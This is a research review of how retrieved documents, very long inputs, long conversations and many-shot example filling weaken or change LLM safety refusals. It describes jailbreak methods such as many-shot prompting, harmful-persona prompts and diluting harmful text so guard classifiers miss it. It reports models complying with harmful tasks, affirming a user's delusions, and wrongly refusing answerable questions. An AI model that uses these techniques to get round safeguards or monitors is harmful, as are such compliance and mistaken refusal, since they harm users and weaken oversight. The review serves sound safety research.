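Yu and colleagues found that most of the loss came with the first document. They built three Wikipedia agents on Llama-3.2-3B and estimated search quality with HoVer, a set of factual claims to verify. Recall is the share of needed documents that appeared in the first five results.

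| Agent | Documents per search | Search rounds | Recall on HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 1 | 1 | 26.7% |
| Repeated search | 10 | 4 | 16.8% |
| Repeated search with optimized queries | 10 | 4 | 49.7% |

The agent with a single search had notably lower refusal rates and safety scores than the bare model. The agent with repeated searches did only slightly worse than the single-search agent. Optimizing the repeated-search agent's queries nearly tripled recall, but the agent was often slightly safer than with ordinary queries.

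Comparing the first two agents does not isolate the effect of the number of documents. The second received more documents but had lower recall, so less relevant documents could have offset any harm from the extra text. Moving from the bare model to the first agent added tools and instructions as well as a document.

The test of search quality used HoVer, which measures how well an agent finds evidence for ordinary claims, such as facts about people and places. An agent that writes better queries for that task would not necessarily retrieve more material relevant to a harmful request. The result shows that an agent can become better at factual search without becoming less safe, but it doesn't show that the content of the documents has no effect on safety.

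Yu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the mere presence of retrieved context makes a model less safe, regardless of its amount or accuracy. The results for random documents and off-topic pages contradict this, since neither raised harm above the level without documents. The findings may differ because even a poor search usually returns something related to the query. If all three of Yu and colleagues' agents received mostly on-topic documents, their experiment would not have detected an effect of relevance.

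In the experiments with web pages, the amount of text also seems to matter less than its subject. When Nawal and colleagues replaced full pages with summaries, the average harm score was still 0.58 points higher than without a page.

### Why the studies disagree

An and colleagues saw unsafe answers rise in most models even when the documents were safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used comparable documents but saw a clear rise only in Qwen. The two studies had no model in common, so differences between models could explain some of the difference in results.

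But the results can also differ for the same model. Yu and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B's refusal rate on SafeArena fell from 92% to 57% when they ran it as a Wikipedia agent. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that on-topic documents did not raise the same model's unsafe response rate. At least part of the disagreement must therefore come from differences between the experiments.

The type of request is a likely cause. An and colleagues included requests for writing, such as a guide to escaping the police or a misleading political speech. A model can write either without finding any particular fact, so an on-topic passage may be enough to get it started. The later benchmark excludes such requests. Its questions often have a specific answer, and when the documents lack it, a model can report that the answer is missing. SafeArena's tasks, which include spreading misinformation and harassment,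 are closer to the requests in the earlier study.

Instructions probably matter too, and models follow them to different degrees. An and colleagues gave eleven models harmless questions with five random documents and told them to use only the documents. A model that fully followed this instruction should have answered none correctly. Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% correctly and Llama-2-70B 21.1%, while Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3%. But when the documents were relevant, Llama-3-8B added its own knowledge to some harmful answers. How closely it followed the instruction seems to have depended on what the documents contained, which would be easy to miss in a test with only one kind of document.

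The studies also measured safety differently. An and colleagues used a single judge with categories as broad as financial advice, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser required two of three judges to agree. Yu and colleagues reported refusals and average safety scores. These choices affect the size of the reported change and could determine whether a study reports a small rise or none.

### An experiment to separate instructions from documents

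None of these studies fully crosses the instruction with the documents. A two-by-two experiment could do so by giving a model the same harmful questions in four settings:

| Instruction | Unrelated documents | On-topic documents without the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Use your own knowledge" | A | B |
| "Use the documents and your own knowledge" | C | D |

Both instructions allow the model to use what it knows, so neither gives it an easy reason to decline when the documents lack the answer. An and colleagues came closest to setting D when they tested an instruction like the one in the second row, but they did not pair harmful questions with unrelated documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested both kinds of document, but only with an instruction to answer from the documents alone.

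If A to D stand for the unsafe response rates, the effect of the subject is B − A under the first instruction and D − C under the second. The difference between these effects is the interaction:

interaction = (D − C) − (B − A)

If the neutral-channel assumption holds, B − A and D − C should both be close to zero. If the subject of the documents matters by itself, both should be positive. If the instruction matters by itself, C and D should be higher than A and B by similar amounts. If, as An and colleagues hypothesize, safety training did not cover summarizing relevant sources, the rise should be mainly in D, making the interaction positive.

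All four settings should use the same number of documents, of the same length, and include both factual questions and requests for writing. A fifth setting without documents would show whether adding any text changes the result. Researchers would also need to record why a model declined. Harmless requests would be a useful control, because documents can make models refuse those too. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines refusals of harmless requests by varying the mix and number of harmful passages.

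The experiment would need more than 346 questions. If about 10% of responses were unsafe in each setting, the margin of error for the interaction with 346 questions would be about 6 percentage points, too wide to detect a modest effect. With the 5,592 questions that An and colleagues used, it would be about 1.6 points. These estimates treat the four settings as independent samples, and using the same questions in each would probably narrow the margin.

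### Limits of the current evidence

The five models in the main benchmark were small, and each answered every question once in each condition. The team turned off random sampling, so repeating a prompt should give much the same answer, but slightly different wording or documents might change it. This matters most where the differences are small. Phi, for example, answered only about eight more questions correctly with on-topic documents than without documents.

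Wikipedia was the only source, and all the text was in English. The models had probably seen many of the articles in training, which would help them answer without retrieved documents. A company's private documents would be new to a model, so a harmful answer in them could help it more than a Wikipedia article does. Deployed systems may also have filters and safety instructions that the researchers left out.

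Indira Saravanan and Fraser also conclude that long context alone does not make models unsafe, but the random documents they used are too short to test this well. In one example from the benchmark, the three random documents total about 8,300 characters, compared with 9,200 for the single oracle document and 33,900 for the three on-topic ones. One of the random documents has only 32 characters. Even the largest possible set, three documents of 12,000 characters each, would fill only a small part of a modern context window.

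## Experiments with long inputs and long conversations

Other researchers tested much longer inputs. They gave models texts of several thousand words, padded harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens, or held conversations of up to 15 turns. Longer input often changed how models handled harmful requests, making some models refuse less and others more. In several of these tests, the subject of the text mattered more than its length.

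### Safety with and without a long text

The texts in the *LongSafety* benchmark average 5,424 words. To build it, 46 annotators searched the web for keywords such as "money laundering" and "academic dishonesty" and wrote three harmful instructions for each text they collected. Of the three, the team kept the one that seemed most likely to cause an unsafe answer. For example, a request for three methods of drug dealing comes with a text about how suburban and inner-city dealers handle conflict.

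The team tested 16 models with and without the texts. Three copies of GPT-4o mini judged the answers together. One listed the risks in the instruction, one summarized the text, and one gave the verdict. The verdicts matched human labels on 92% of 500 answers. The benchmark reports the share of safe answers.

All 16 models scored lower with the text. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.2% to 13.4%, GPT-4o from 73.7% to 40.4%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 89.9% to 77.7%. Only the two Claude models stayed above 55%. A model's score without the text did not reliably predict its score with it. For example, Llama-3.1-8B dropped from second to seventh among the eight open models when the text was added.

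The average safety rate also depended on the type of task. With the text, it was 46.3% for answering questions but below 30% for generating new content, brainstorming, summarizing and rewriting. This is consistent with the earlier suggestion that on-topic text affects requests for writing more than requests for a specific fact.

However, some of these instructions make little sense without the text. One asks the model to rewrite "the article" to claim that all wars are just. A model that receives no article may ask for it, and a judge would presumably rate that response as safe. Rewriting and summarizing tasks make up 361 of the 1,543 cases, though many of their instructions make sense without the text.

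### A stricter rule for the long inputs

The two scores are also calculated differently. With the text, each model answered twice, once with the instruction before the text and once with it after, and a case counts as safe only if both answers are safe. Without the text, each model answered once, so it had one fewer chance to fail.

Suppose the text had no effect and the two answers were independent. Llama-3.1-8B would then pass both with a probability of

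0.742 × 0.742 ≈ 0.55

The stricter rule alone could therefore lower its score from 74% to 55%, but not to 13%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for other models.

| Model | Safe without the text | Safe in both orders with the text | Expected from the stricter rule alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
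| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.3% | 48.3% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2% | 37.1% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2% | 31.3% | 52.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

The stricter rule could account for most of the fall in Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and all of it in Mixtral. It explains much less than half of the fall in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

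Two answers to the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, since a model that refuses in one order will probably refuse in the other. The expected score would then be higher than the figure in the last column, and more of the fall would be due to the text.

A more cautious estimate needs no assumption about independence. Let a and b be a model's safety rates in the two orders. The share of cases that are safe in at least one order is a + b minus the share that are safe in both, and it cannot exceed 100%. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives

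(a + b) / 2 ≤ (100% + 13.4%) / 2 = 56.7%

Averaged over the two orders, the text must have lowered its safety rate by at least 17.5 percentage points. The same calculation gives at least 3.5 points for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it gives about 1 point, which could be due to chance. The real falls may be much larger, but working out their size would require separate rates for the two orders instead of the combined score.

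### Relevance and length tested separately

*LongSafety* used two smaller tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1 models to find out whether the subject or the length of the text was responsible. One test paired 400 instructions with their original text, a text about a different safety issue, randomly chosen words, or no text. For each instruction, the three texts were the same length.

All the models were least safe with the original, relevant text. The differences between the three kinds of text were large for the GPT-4o models and small for the Llama models. Relevant text sharply lowered the Llama models' safety rate, so the small differences imply that random words lowered it considerably too. In the earlier experiments, the random documents that made small models safer came with an instruction to answer only from them, whereas *LongSafety* joined the text to the request without such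 an instruction.

To test the effect of length, the team took 200 cases with texts of more than 8,000 words and cut each text into 100-word paragraphs. GPT-4o mini scored the paragraphs for relevance, and the team built shorter texts from the highest-scoring ones. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the texts got longer. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with about the first 500 words and changed little after that.

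The steady fall in the Llama models is good evidence that length has an effect, because the added paragraphs were less relevant than those already there. The flat results for GPT-4o are harder to interpret. Length may have had no effect, or the extra text may have done some harm but also offset it by diluting the most relevant paragraphs.

Models gave information that was not in the texts they had read, as An and colleagues had also found with Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o mini listed several methods of attack after reading a text on cybersecurity that described none. Llama-3.1-8B gave tips for writing fake news, and these tips were not in its text either. Both models refused the same requests without the texts, so the texts seem to have changed their willingness to answer more than their ability.

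The order of the parts could also matter. In two published examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B complied when the harmful instruction came before the text and answered safely when it came after, but two hand-picked cases can't show how common this is. The team suggests that the thousands of words following the instruction distract a model from how harmful the instruction is.

### Harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

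In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested much longer inputs. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, which simulates tools such as web search and social media posting, and added up to 200,000 tokens of other text. In the main tests, this text consisted of random tokens placed after the task. They also ran a harmless version of each task to measure whether the model could still do the work.

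The four models reacted very differently:

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% | Fell to zero |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the most tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit of its context window | Fell by about 10 percentage points |

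The paper gives two different figures for the fall in Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate on harmful tasks. In the abstract, the rate falls from about 80% to about 10%. In the results section, it falls to half its starting level, which would be about 40%. Both falls are large, but only the second would leave the model refusing a substantial share of the tasks.

The percentages are also based on few tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues used the easiest version of AgentHarm's 44 public tasks, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first. A refusal rate of 5% means about two tasks were refused, and 40% means about 18. The team ran each test at least three times, which reduces random variation but does not add new kinds of task.

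Random tokens are an artificial kind of padding, so the team also tried unrelated fiction, descriptions of other tasks, and Wikipedia articles and textbooks on subjects related to the task. GPT-4.1-nano completed harmful tasks best with fiction, followed by related text, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Related text therefore did not make the model more likely to complete a harmful task than unrelated fiction did, which differs from the *LongSafety* results. However, the two studies measured different things, because completing a task with tools requires ability as well as willingness.

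Placing random tokens before the task reduced performance less than placing them after it, in both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models handle an instruction better when it is close to the point where they start to act. This could also explain the two examples in which models recognized a harmful instruction only when it came at the end of a long text. Placing a harmful instruction there may help a model notice the harm, but it may also help the model carry out the task if it fails to refuse.

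Some refusals came only after the model had called tools. For example, a model might search for material for a disinformation campaign and then decline to post the result. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but in Grok 4 Fast their share grew as the padding got longer. A refusal rate that counts them the same as immediate refusals overstates safety, since the agent may already have done something harmful.

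### How lost ability can look like safety

AgentHarm's harm score measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell to about a third of its original level with 200,000 tokens of padding, but this drop alone does not show that long inputs made the model much safer.

As a rough approximation, the harm score is the product of two things:

harm score ≈ share of tasks not refused × ability to complete them

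The share of tasks that GPT-4.1-nano did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%, and its performance on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Together these changes would multiply the harm score by

(0.60 / 0.95) × (0.40 / 0.80) ≈ 0.63 × 0.50 ≈ 0.32

This estimate is close to the drop that Hadeliya and colleagues observed, and lost ability accounts for more of the drop than refusals do. The estimate is approximate because an agent can earn partial credit before refusing, and models sometimes refuse even harmless tasks.

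Grok 4 Fast is a more extreme case. With 200,000 tokens of padding, it refused fewer harmful tasks but could no longer complete even harmless ones. Its low harm score at that length is therefore almost no evidence that it was unwilling to do harmful tasks. A newer model that could still complete tasks at that length could be dangerous if it also refused less often.

Refusals can also rise for reasons unrelated to harm, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the increase they saw. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, provides an example with no harmful requests. Eliav generated a fictional encyclopedia of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures and gave models sections of up to 512,000 tokens. Some questions contained a false premise, such as a width of 500,000 kilometers for a star that the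 text listed at 412,000.

A model could correct the error, agree with it, or decline to answer. The table gives the share of false-premise questions that each model declined to answer.

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 512,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70.4% | 89.6% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 25.0% |
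| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 12.5% | 36.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 8.8% | 15.4% | Not tested |

All five models declined to answer far more often with the longest text they received than with the shortest, though the rate did not always rise steadily with length. In this report's terms, these are missing-information refusals, and they are mistaken because the correct answer was in the text. The models rarely accepted the false premise, doing so at most 8.3% of the time in any condition.

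Eliav used much newer models than the other studies of length, so the problem has not disappeared with better training. If a researcher gave these models harmful questions with equally long inputs, some would probably decline because they had failed to find the relevant passage. A researcher who only counted refusals would wrongly attribute these to safety training, but could detect the mistake by also asking harmless questions with inputs of the same length, as in the AgentHarm tests.

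### Finding harmful passages in long text

Long inputs could weaken refusals because models fail to notice the harmful part. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested how well models find harmful sentences when explicitly asked to look for them. They mixed toxic, offensive or hateful sentences with harmless ones, numbered all the sentences, and asked Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to list the harmful ones. Most inputs had between 600 and 6,000 tokens, and some had up to 30,000.

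Given one sentence at a time, the models caught nearly all the harmful ones but raised many false alarms. Llama-3 found 98% of the toxic comments in one dataset, but it flagged 37% of all comments as toxic when only 11% were. Given many sentences together, it flagged a number much closer to the true one, but it missed more of the harmful sentences and often flagged the wrong ones.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser then kept the number of harmful sentences the same and added harmless ones. All three models became worse at detecting the harmful sentences. They also detected implicit harm, such as a hateful remark without slurs, less well than explicit harm. Models generally found harmful sentences most easily at the beginning of the input and least easily at the end. The two cases in which models overlooked a harmful instruction at the beginning showed the opposite pattern, but they involved recognizing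 the instruction across thousands of words, whereas the position test used inputs of only 1,500 tokens.

Adding harmless sentences to an input makes it longer and also makes the harmful share smaller. *LongGuard* (2026) separates these effects in guard models, which are classifiers that screen text for unsafe content. It reports that the share of unsafe content the guards caught fell by 50 percentage points, on average across 15 sets of results, as inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens. Their accuracy on safe content fell by only about 1 point.

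In one version of the test, the added text was harmless, and detection fell from 76% to 25%. In another, the added text repeated the unsafe passage, which kept the harmful share high, and detection fell from about 85% to 68%. Length alone therefore lowered detection by about 18 points, compared with 51 points when the harmful passage was also diluted. Dilution seems to reduce detection more than length does, at least for guard models.

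These results concern finding harmful material in a long text, which is a different task from refusing a harmful request. In the *LongSafety* cases, the request is short and plain, and many of the texts are harmless articles about a harmful subject. Dilution may help explain why a model overlooks such a request among thousands of other words, but it does not explain why relevant text reduced safety more than irrelevant text of the same length. The sentences Ghorbanpour and Fraser used were also unconnected social media posts and comments, so harmful material might be easier or harder to find in a coherent document.

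### Drift in long conversations

In a conversation, the supplied context includes the model's own earlier answers. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined whether models gradually leave their usual role as a helpful assistant, a change they call persona drift. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose internal activations they could measure.

They first had each model play 275 characters, including an editor, an oracle and a ghost. For each character, five different prompts and 240 questions produced 1,200 responses, from which a judge removed those that did not fit the role. The team averaged the activations for each character and did the same for the model's ordinary answers. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

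Assistant Axis = average for ordinary answers − average for all fully played characters

A response's position on the axis indicates how closely the model's activations resemble those of its usual assistant role. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the assistant end, and roles such as bard and ghost lie near the other. The axis is also close to the main direction along which the characters' activations differ, which suggests that it reflects an important distinction inside the models and not just an artifact of the formula.

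Other language models then played users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. All three tested models showed this pattern, whichever of three other models played the user.

The number of turns was probably not the main cause. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in a response's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept the model in its usual role, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience moved it away. Earlier turns can still matter indirectly, because users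 in a long conversation often write messages they would not have sent at the start.

To test whether drift leads to harm, Lu and colleagues wrote 2,750 opening turns in which the model played a character and answered an unrelated question. They followed each with 440 harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers in the second turn more often when its first answer was further from the assistant end of the axis. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounted for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

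Playing a demon also led to more harmful answers than playing an angel, although both roles were about equally far from the assistant role. Moving away from the assistant role seems to make harmful behavior possible without making it certain.

This experiment is evidence against the neutral-channel assumption, because an opening on an unrelated subject gave the model no information it could use to answer the harmful request. But each opening included an instruction to play a character, which ordinary documents do not contain. The team did not add the same harmful requests to the therapy and philosophy conversations, so the evidence that ordinary conversations cause drift comes from a different experiment than the evidence that drift leads to harmful answers.

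A few conversations connect the two. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen, by then far from the assistant end, told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind and failed to recognize it as an emergency. In both cases the model failed to respond safely to a vulnerable person, and a test made up of plainly harmful requests would miss such failures.

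Ordinary requests could also move a model back toward its normal behavior. One conversation began with a prompt telling Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and Qwen answered several unethical questions. After the user asked a few practical questions about investing and research, Qwen's activations returned to the normal range. It then refused half the time when asked how to obtain a fake passport. The added conversation made Qwen safer, which is hard to explain if length alone weakens refusals.

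### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues tested a way to keep a model near its usual role. Activation capping leaves the model alone while its activations are within a normal range and corrects them when they move too far from the assistant end. At each chosen layer of the model, it applies the formula

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along that axis. The threshold τ is the lowest position the method allows. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the position up to 5. The part of h perpendicular to v stays the same.

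The team set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions in a large sample of assistant and character responses, close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. Capping a single layer was not enough. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

They measured the effect on 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to adopt a harmful persona. Without capping, these produced harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time across the three models studied. Capping reduced the rate by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks would still work after a reduction of that size. The team chose the settings by comparing results on the same kinds of test, so the method might do somewhat worse on new ones.

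There is less evidence that capping helps in long conversations. Lu and colleagues replayed four conversations with capping, keeping the user messages the same. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognized the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. These are clear improvements, but a real user would have reacted to the new answers, and four examples are too few to estimate a failure rate.

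Capping requires access to a model's activations, so a company that uses a model only through its developer's interface could not add it. None of the three models was a frontier system, and the team turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. They recommend repeating the work on reasoning models and with human users.

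## Experiments that fill the context with examples

Other researchers filled the input with example exchanges in which an assistant fulfils harmful requests. With enough of these examples, many models also fulfilled the harmful request that followed.

### The 2024 finding

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues gave models invented conversations in which an assistant complied with one harmful request after another, ending with a new harmful request. Claude 2.0 still refused after five examples but consistently complied after 256. On requests involving deception, discrimination and similar misuse, its share of harmful answers was still rising when the prompt reached nearly 70,000 tokens. The team also asked Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy. About 128 examples were enough to make all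 five models give the undesirable answers.

The examples did not have to match the subject of the final request. When they covered every category of misuse except deception, Claude 2.0 complied with requests involving deception about as often as when they covered deception itself. Examples drawn only from discrimination had no such effect. A varied set seems to teach a model that the assistant answers anything, which is a broader lesson than it learns from a narrow set.

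This is clearer evidence against the neutral-channel assumption than most of the results with documents. Examples about other subjects give a model no help in answering the final request, so they must have changed its willingness to answer.

All five models are now old. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company warned other developers and added some defenses to its own systems before publication.

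### The power law

Anil and colleagues measured the effect with the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer. This is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a particular answer, with the sign reversed. An answer that is certain scores 0, and less likely answers score higher. The measure can detect a change even when the model still refuses almost every time. The team found that it followed a power law:

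−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

- P is the probability of the harmful answer.
- E is the average over many requests and sets of examples.
- n is the number of examples.
- C sets the starting level. The formula has no value at n = 0, but with one example it gives C + K.
- α is the slope, which determines how quickly the score falls as examples accumulate.
- K is the level that the score approaches with an unlimited number of examples.

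If K is 0, the relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

The following invented numbers show how the formula works when K is 0 and the answer is a single word. The percentages are the corresponding probabilities.

| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 (0.03%) | 16.0 (0.00001%) | 8.0 (0.03%) |
| 4 | 4.0 (1.8%) | 8.0 (0.03%) | 5.7 (0.35%) |
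| 16 | 2.0 (13.5%) | 4.0 (1.8%) | 4.0 (1.8%) |
| 64 | 1.0 (36.8%) | 2.0 (13.5%) | 2.8 (5.9%) |
| 256 | 0.5 (60.7%) | 1.0 (36.8%) | 2.0 (13.5%) |

In the second column, the first 15 additional examples lower the score by 6, and the next 240 lower it by only 1.5. The third column shows a model with a higher starting level. It looks far safer with one example, but it needs only four times as many examples to reach each probability in the second column. The last column shows a model with a flatter slope, which gives more protection as the input grows. It would need 4,096 examples to reach a probability of 36.8%, compared with 64 in the second column.

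### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues measured how the power law changed during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised its starting level, so models became less likely to give a harmful answer when the input held few examples, but neither reduced its slope. The team concluded that more training of the same kind would not protect a model at every input length, though it might be enough for a model with a limited context window. They found the same pattern when they trained models to give safe answers to inputs filled with harmful examples, but later work disputes that result.

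They suspected that the slope stayed the same because the effect is a form of in-context learning. Models also followed power laws on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions, where more examples made the correct answer more likely. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family generally needed fewer examples to give harmful answers, which would make sense if they are better at learning from examples. Yu and colleagues found the opposite with retrieval, which lowered refusals less in larger models. If the harmful answers and the improvement on harmless tasks both come from in-context learning, it could be difficult to prevent the first without weakening the second.

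In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why training might affect only the starting level. They treat a model as uncertain about which of several tasks it is doing, with each example counting as evidence for one of them. For two tasks, complying and refusing, a simplified version of their formula is

odds of complying after n examples = starting odds × r^n

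Here r is how many times more likely each example would be if the task were complying instead of refusing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the starting odds are one to a million and r is 2. The odds become roughly even after 20 examples. Training that makes the starting odds a thousand times lower raises the number needed by only about 10. The power law would usually predict a longer delay, but in both formulas training delays the harmful answer without preventing it.

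Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They found that the training lowered the starting probability of harmful behavior but did not reduce how readily examples brought it back. This agrees with the earlier result on Claude.

The power law is weaker evidence for any particular mechanism. Arora and colleagues fitted four formulas to results from small models trained on artificial data, and all four described the full results about equally well. When they fitted the formulas to only the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 4.9% and the power law 6.2%.

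### Replications on smaller models

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B. It also used two other models to judge whether Llama's responses were appropriate. The table gives the share judged inappropriate, averaged over the two judges. Each figure is based on 100 requests.

| What the examples showed | No examples | 4 examples | Most examples tested |
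|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful questions, set 1 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 45% |
| Answers to harmful questions, set 2 | 1% | 6.5% | 29% |
| Answers to harmful questions, set 3 | 1.5% | 3% | 21.5% |
| Insults to the user | 2% | 42% | 96.5% |

The largest number of examples was 28 for the third set and 48 for the others. Four examples made little difference to the model's answers to harmful questions but caused it to insult users in 42% of cases. Safety training may protect less against rudeness than against giving dangerous information, or rudeness may be easier to copy because it requires no special knowledge.

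Ackerman and Panickssery stopped at these numbers because they assumed the model's context window was 8,192 tokens. Llama 3.1 accepts up to 128,000, so the results do not show what happens when the window is full. They also found that fine-tuning could flatten the slope, which Anil and colleagues had not achieved.

The effect also appears in Italian. In *Compromesso!* (2024), Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger took 418 harmful questions from two English datasets, generated compliant answers with an uncensored model, and translated the questions and answers into Italian. They used these pairs as examples to test six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the models gave unsafe responses 68% of the time after one example and 84% after 32. A GPT-4 classifier labeled the responses and agreed with a human on 99% of 300 sampled responses.

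The team divided the negative log-likelihood by the number of tokens to make answers of different lengths comparable. This score fell in all six models as the number of examples increased, with clearly diminishing returns. A power law predicts this pattern, because each doubling of the number of examples cuts the score by the same proportion.

Pernisi and colleagues did not report a result without examples or compare the same questions in English. The high rate of unsafe responses after one example could therefore be due to that example, to weak safety training in small models, or to the language. Gemma 2B gave fewer unsafe responses at 32 examples only because it began to produce nonsense, which the classifier counted as safe. In the tests with 200,000 tokens of padding, a loss of ability had also looked like safety.

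### What newer models learn from mixed examples

Adding examples also lengthens the input, so a rise in compliance could come from length alone. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) kept the number of examples the same and changed how many were harmful. In the harmless examples, an assistant helped with an ordinary request. If models learned only that the assistant complies, both kinds of example should have had the same effect.

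The team tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests with up to 128 examples. Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose, while the compliance rate of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B stayed close to its low starting level. The team kept the number of examples the same and limited differences in their length, so the first three models must have responded to the content of the examples. Not all newer models are resistant, since Gemma-4-31B complied more often and Google released Gemma 4 in 2026.

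Dai and Patel then kept the number of harmful examples the same and added harmless ones. They fitted the results to the formula

log odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

where N_h is the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of harmless ones. The sign of β₂ shows whether harmless examples raise or lower compliance with harmful requests.

| Model | β₂ | Change in odds from adding 32 harmless examples (calculated) |
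|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | About −50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | About −46% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | Not statistically reliable |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | About +12% |

The harmless examples made Gemma and Llama safer even though few of the examples concerned safety. They also made the input longer, so length alone cannot explain the effect of harmful examples in these models. Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful exchanges reinforce a model's usual role. This is similar to how practical questions moved Qwen back toward that role in the persona drift research.

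OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from different stages of training, so the effect of examples can be compared across stages. After supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples raised compliance with harmful requests (β₂ = +0.092). The effect disappeared after preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. At the earlier stage, the model seems not to have fully learned the difference between being helpful and complying with any request. This result comes from one model family, but it shows that training can change how a model responds to examples.

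Models can also copy the format of example answers without copying their compliance. When every example answer began with the same neutral word, Llama-3.1-8B used that word in 86.9% of its refusals, while Gemma almost never did. Dai and Patel counted any response that was not a refusal as compliance, so their compliance rates do not measure how harmful the answers were.

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) concluded instead that the length of the input matters more than what the examples show. However, its main tests also included an instruction written to weaken safety. That instruction may explain the disagreement, since the same models mostly resisted the attacks when given a safe instruction.

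In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic stated that Opus 4, like earlier models, was still susceptible to this method "with effort". The assessment did not include the safeguards outside the model that Anthropic mainly relies on to prevent the most serious misuse.

### How far this applies to ordinary use

Few ordinary users would produce these conditions by accident. Anil and colleagues noted that ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented conversation histories, so the basic method required the developer API. In a real conversation, the model writes the earlier answers itself, so if it refuses harmful requests, the history fills with refusals.

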